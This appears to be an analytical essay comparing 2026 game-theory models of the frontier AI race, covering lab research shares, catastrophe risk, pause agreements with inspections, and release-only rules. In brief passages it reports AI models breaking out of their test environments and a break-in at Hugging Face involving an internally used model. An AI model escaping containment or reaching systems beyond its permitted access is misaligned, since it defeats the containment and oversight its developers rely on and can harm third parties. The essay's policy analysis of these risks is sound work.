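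These results depend on a race that happens once, with a single winner and no chance to respond to what a rival does. Teams can slow development only by taking more precautions. The formal model predicts that a leader will be most careful when it is far ahead. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits this prediction, since Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September don't fit well, because Anthropic was a close competitor. But teams in the formal model learn nothing about the danger during the race, whereas OpenAI paused after its models had broken out of their test environments.

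### A prize for arriving early

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose their speed. The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, chooses the share x for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

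Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its pace. With the model's baseline numbers, a lab finishes the takeoff after

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)) months

At x = 50 percent, this gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25 percent adds only four months, partly because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

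Labs want to finish early because only one of them can win the commercial prize, such as market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize's value for every lab, and faster research makes a catastrophe more likely because safety knowledge has less time to build up.

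A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

hurdle under a common rule = r

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how sensitive the prize is to a month's head start (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half). With three labs, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

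The gap has two causes. A lab that slows down alone makes only its own research safer, while a common rule makes all three labs' research safer. The lab also gives up some of its chance of winning the prize, whereas a common rule leaves every lab's chances unchanged because they all arrive at the same time.

| Three labs | Compute used for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
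| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Competing labs therefore get through the takeoff almost four times as fast as labs under the best common rule. However, only the 69 months is an output of the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, which is reasonable because it matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Because of these choices, the model can't be evidence that labs race at this speed.

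That output depends heavily on how dangerous the takeoff is. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the best common rule sets research at 0.72 percent of computing power, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months by the formula above. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize for speed, so the prize isn't needed to explain the race.

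The estimate of how much the prize matters also changes a lot with the assumptions. When racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if labs already took full account of the danger from their own research, removing the prize would account for only 39 percent of that gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the risk from racing is 25 percent.

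### When one lab slows down

Gan calculates the labs' research shares and the resulting risk when one of the three cuts its research and the other two respond freely. The finishing dates below come from putting those shares into the formula for T.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | First lab finishes after | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to use the restrained lab's share |
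|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, so that its own takeoff lasts 69 months, the first of the other labs to finish is delayed by only about two months.

The rivals slow down a little because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, up from one third. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and its gain from a month's head start falls by about a tenth relative to what it has at stake. The rest of the incentive to race remains because the two rivals still compete with each other. If the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other value, slight restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

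This fits what happened in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced its first training pause, and showed no sign of slowing in response. This is weak evidence, because the pause was short and Anthropic must have done most of the work on Fable 5.1 before it began. The model also helps explain how company heads could endorse pacing together within a day of Amodei's essay and then do little on their own, because each would gain from a rule that bound all of them but lose by following it alone.

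Gan expects that the September White House accord will not slow the race, because it asks for safety controls and audits but lets labs choose how much research they do. Audits might still make labs devote more computing power to safety. In the model, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent at every lab cuts the risk from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which would shorten the takeoff to about 16 months. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 percent.

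The prediction that audits would speed labs up is hard to believe. In the model, labs put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this only because the model doesn't count the revenue they would lose. A real lab that put more into safety would have to take some of it from research. The narrower prediction, that the accord won't slow labs down, is more plausible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed no lasting slowdown in the two months after the signing, and Anthropic's training delay in November was part of Amodei's own plan.

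More labs make the race harder to slow. In Gan's calculations, two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, three spend 50 percent, and four spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs can spend a smaller share of their computing power on research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

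*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gets a similar result when firms divide a fixed pool of resources, because the share of the pool that goes into speed rises with the number of firms. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. By these results, a restriction could lose much of its value if it led Europe to fund its own frontier developers.

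### Slowing down without a rule

Labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. Real companies can watch each other and adjust, which could make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

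Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Let λ be the effective hazard, a measure of the danger of racing. Two cutoffs then separate three outcomes:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep pace with safety forever.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
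- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simpler game, where two developers each commit to safe or unsafe development. If both are safe, each expects 59 points. A developer that is unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Safety can therefore last only if unsafe development carries at least about a 52 percent risk of disaster. Between 52 and 92 percent, either safe or unsafe development can be stable. The thresholds come from made-up payoffs, but they show how a developer could know its methods were very dangerous and still have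 reason to use them.

The events of September look most like the middle region, because several company heads said they would slow down together but not alone. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do. A company that can show its rivals it has slowed may persuade them to follow, even if no government forces them to. But statements of support are weak evidence of a company's plans, because they are easy to make and a firm that meant to race would also benefit from persuading its rivals to slow down.

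### A leader, a follower and a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns to two countries. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research adds a constant a per month, the follower catches up after

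(1 / δ) × ln(1 + δG / a) months

Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with one fifth of its progress coming from its own research and four fifths from diffusion. If the gap is measured in months of progress, then G = 6, a = 0.2 and δG = 0.8. The follower then needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

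Gan's full model uses the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. The lag is in the middle of the four-to-eight-month range that seems reasonable for China in 2026. The catch-up time comes from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has observed it.

If both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months, the visible gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. The later in the pause a country secretly resumes research, the faster it can catch up, so the other has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

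To see when this would end cooperation, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes research and the cheater gets 1.0. Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m per month, and the response window lasts w months, so they catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

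m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

But inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a larger reduction than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can hold together only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Inspection rate needed, per month | Can the agreement hold? |
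|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

In the model, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs a month to restart its research after finding a violation, the limit falls to month 14.8. If both countries also promise the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the limit rises to month 25.5.

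These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the countries' payoffs without evidence. Even at the required inspection rate, a cheater would succeed about 68 percent of the time. The threat to resume research also may not be credible. If racing is as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a country that discovers cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Safety research eventually makes the threat credible, but in that scenario the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

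Gan also treats any overtaking as a decisive loss for the leader. But in the calibration, a leader that observes the whole pause while the follower cheats still finishes the takeoff first.

The balance of computing power could shorten the agreement more than any of this. In the baseline, the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would, a gap of about 60 to 1. That is within the range Chinese executives have given. Scott Alexander's estimate is ten to one, and at that ratio the follower's own research would run at about a third of the leader's pace. Gan's results for 27 and 42 percent of the leader's pace suggest the agreement could then last only 2.5 to 8 months.

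The model also assumes that findings are truthful and public. The apparent veto over inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would violate that assumption.

The same model contradicts the simplest argument that a leader loses the race by slowing down. In the baseline, the follower can't overtake as long as the leader uses at least 0.86 percent of its computing power for research. With a tenfold advantage in computing power, the minimum would be about 5 percent, still far below the 50 percent that labs use at full speed. But a leader that slowed this much could end up only just ahead, with almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

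Some ways of slowing down also increase the danger from the follower. If the leader makes its researchers use models from some months earlier, similar to Amodei's proposed waiting period, the leader's own risk falls from 75 to 68 percent. But if the follower races, the global risk rises from 80 to 87 percent, because the delay comes late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. Limiting research to 5 percent of computing power from the start and giving safety 25 percent lowers the global risk to 41 percent. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for limits on computing power over waiting periods.

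The case against waiting periods also depends on the assumption that all danger ends once one country finishes the takeoff. If the danger lasts until both have finished, the waiting period lowers the global risk from 99 to 97 percent.

In all of these calculations, the follower races at full speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If this is right, the United States could slow down for longer than the model suggests. Chinese labs released strong models throughout 2026, but those releases don't show whether the government wants superintelligence or mainly useful products.

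### Rules that limit only release

None of these models includes an order like the one against Fable 5, which delayed sales without stopping research, but their equations can be adapted to include one. In Gan's contest, the prize could depend on when a lab releases its model instead of when it finishes it. If a rule then delays every lab's release by the same number of days, no lab's chance of winning changes. The prize is delayed equally whatever research share a lab chooses, so each lab chooses the same share as before.

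If the rule applies to only one of three equal labs, a 19-day delay lowers that lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 32.3 percent, and a 90-day delay lowers it to 28.6 percent. The lab's gain from speeding up falls by only about 1 percent, even with the 90-day delay. The delayed lab would work harder to catch up if the prize were bigger and ease off if it were smaller. In either version, a release rule does not have the same effect as a limit on research.

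The models leave out the revenue labs would lose under a restriction. In Gan's model, computing power grows at the same rate whether or not labs sell anything. This omission causes a small error if the restriction lasts a few weeks but a large one if it lasts a year.

A release rule could even make voluntary pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that learn about a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, so pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the values of α, β and g used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the maximum lag is 0.09 (in arbitrary time units) at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61, about seven times as long, at a hazard of 0.9.

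Delaying release without slowing research lengthens the lag before rivals learn of a developer's progress. A 30-day review would not lengthen it if the review fits within the weeks the developer already spends testing a model, but Anthropic's open-ended pause in general releases probably does. Evaluators working inside a company can shorten the lag by telling rivals how fast the company is moving. METR's work at Anthropic did this to some extent, even though Anthropic made cuts to the published assessment.

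Here Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals often increases the risk. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn. A firm has less reason to start racing if its rival would see this and race too. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other, so the newer paper is the better guide to pacing. Its main weakness is that it assumes only deployed AI models can cause a disaster, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face in July involved a model that OpenAI was using internally.

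Between countries, a release rule could help the leader by reducing diffusion, the spread of its advances to the follower. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But the follower in that model learns from the leader's newest work whether or not it is on sale, so a release rule would have this effect only if much of the learning came from publicly available AI models. The rule would also have to last much longer than the June suspension, which left older American models on sale.

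The best theoretical case for limiting release comes from models of misuse. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a lab whose AI model would help both attackers and defenders. Releasing it to both at once can leave defenders only keeping pace with attackers, while giving it to defenders first lets them get ahead. The lab chooses the length of the head start by weighing that protection against what it would lose by releasing later. In the paper's model, a delay can be worthwhile even if the lab's research continues at full speed.
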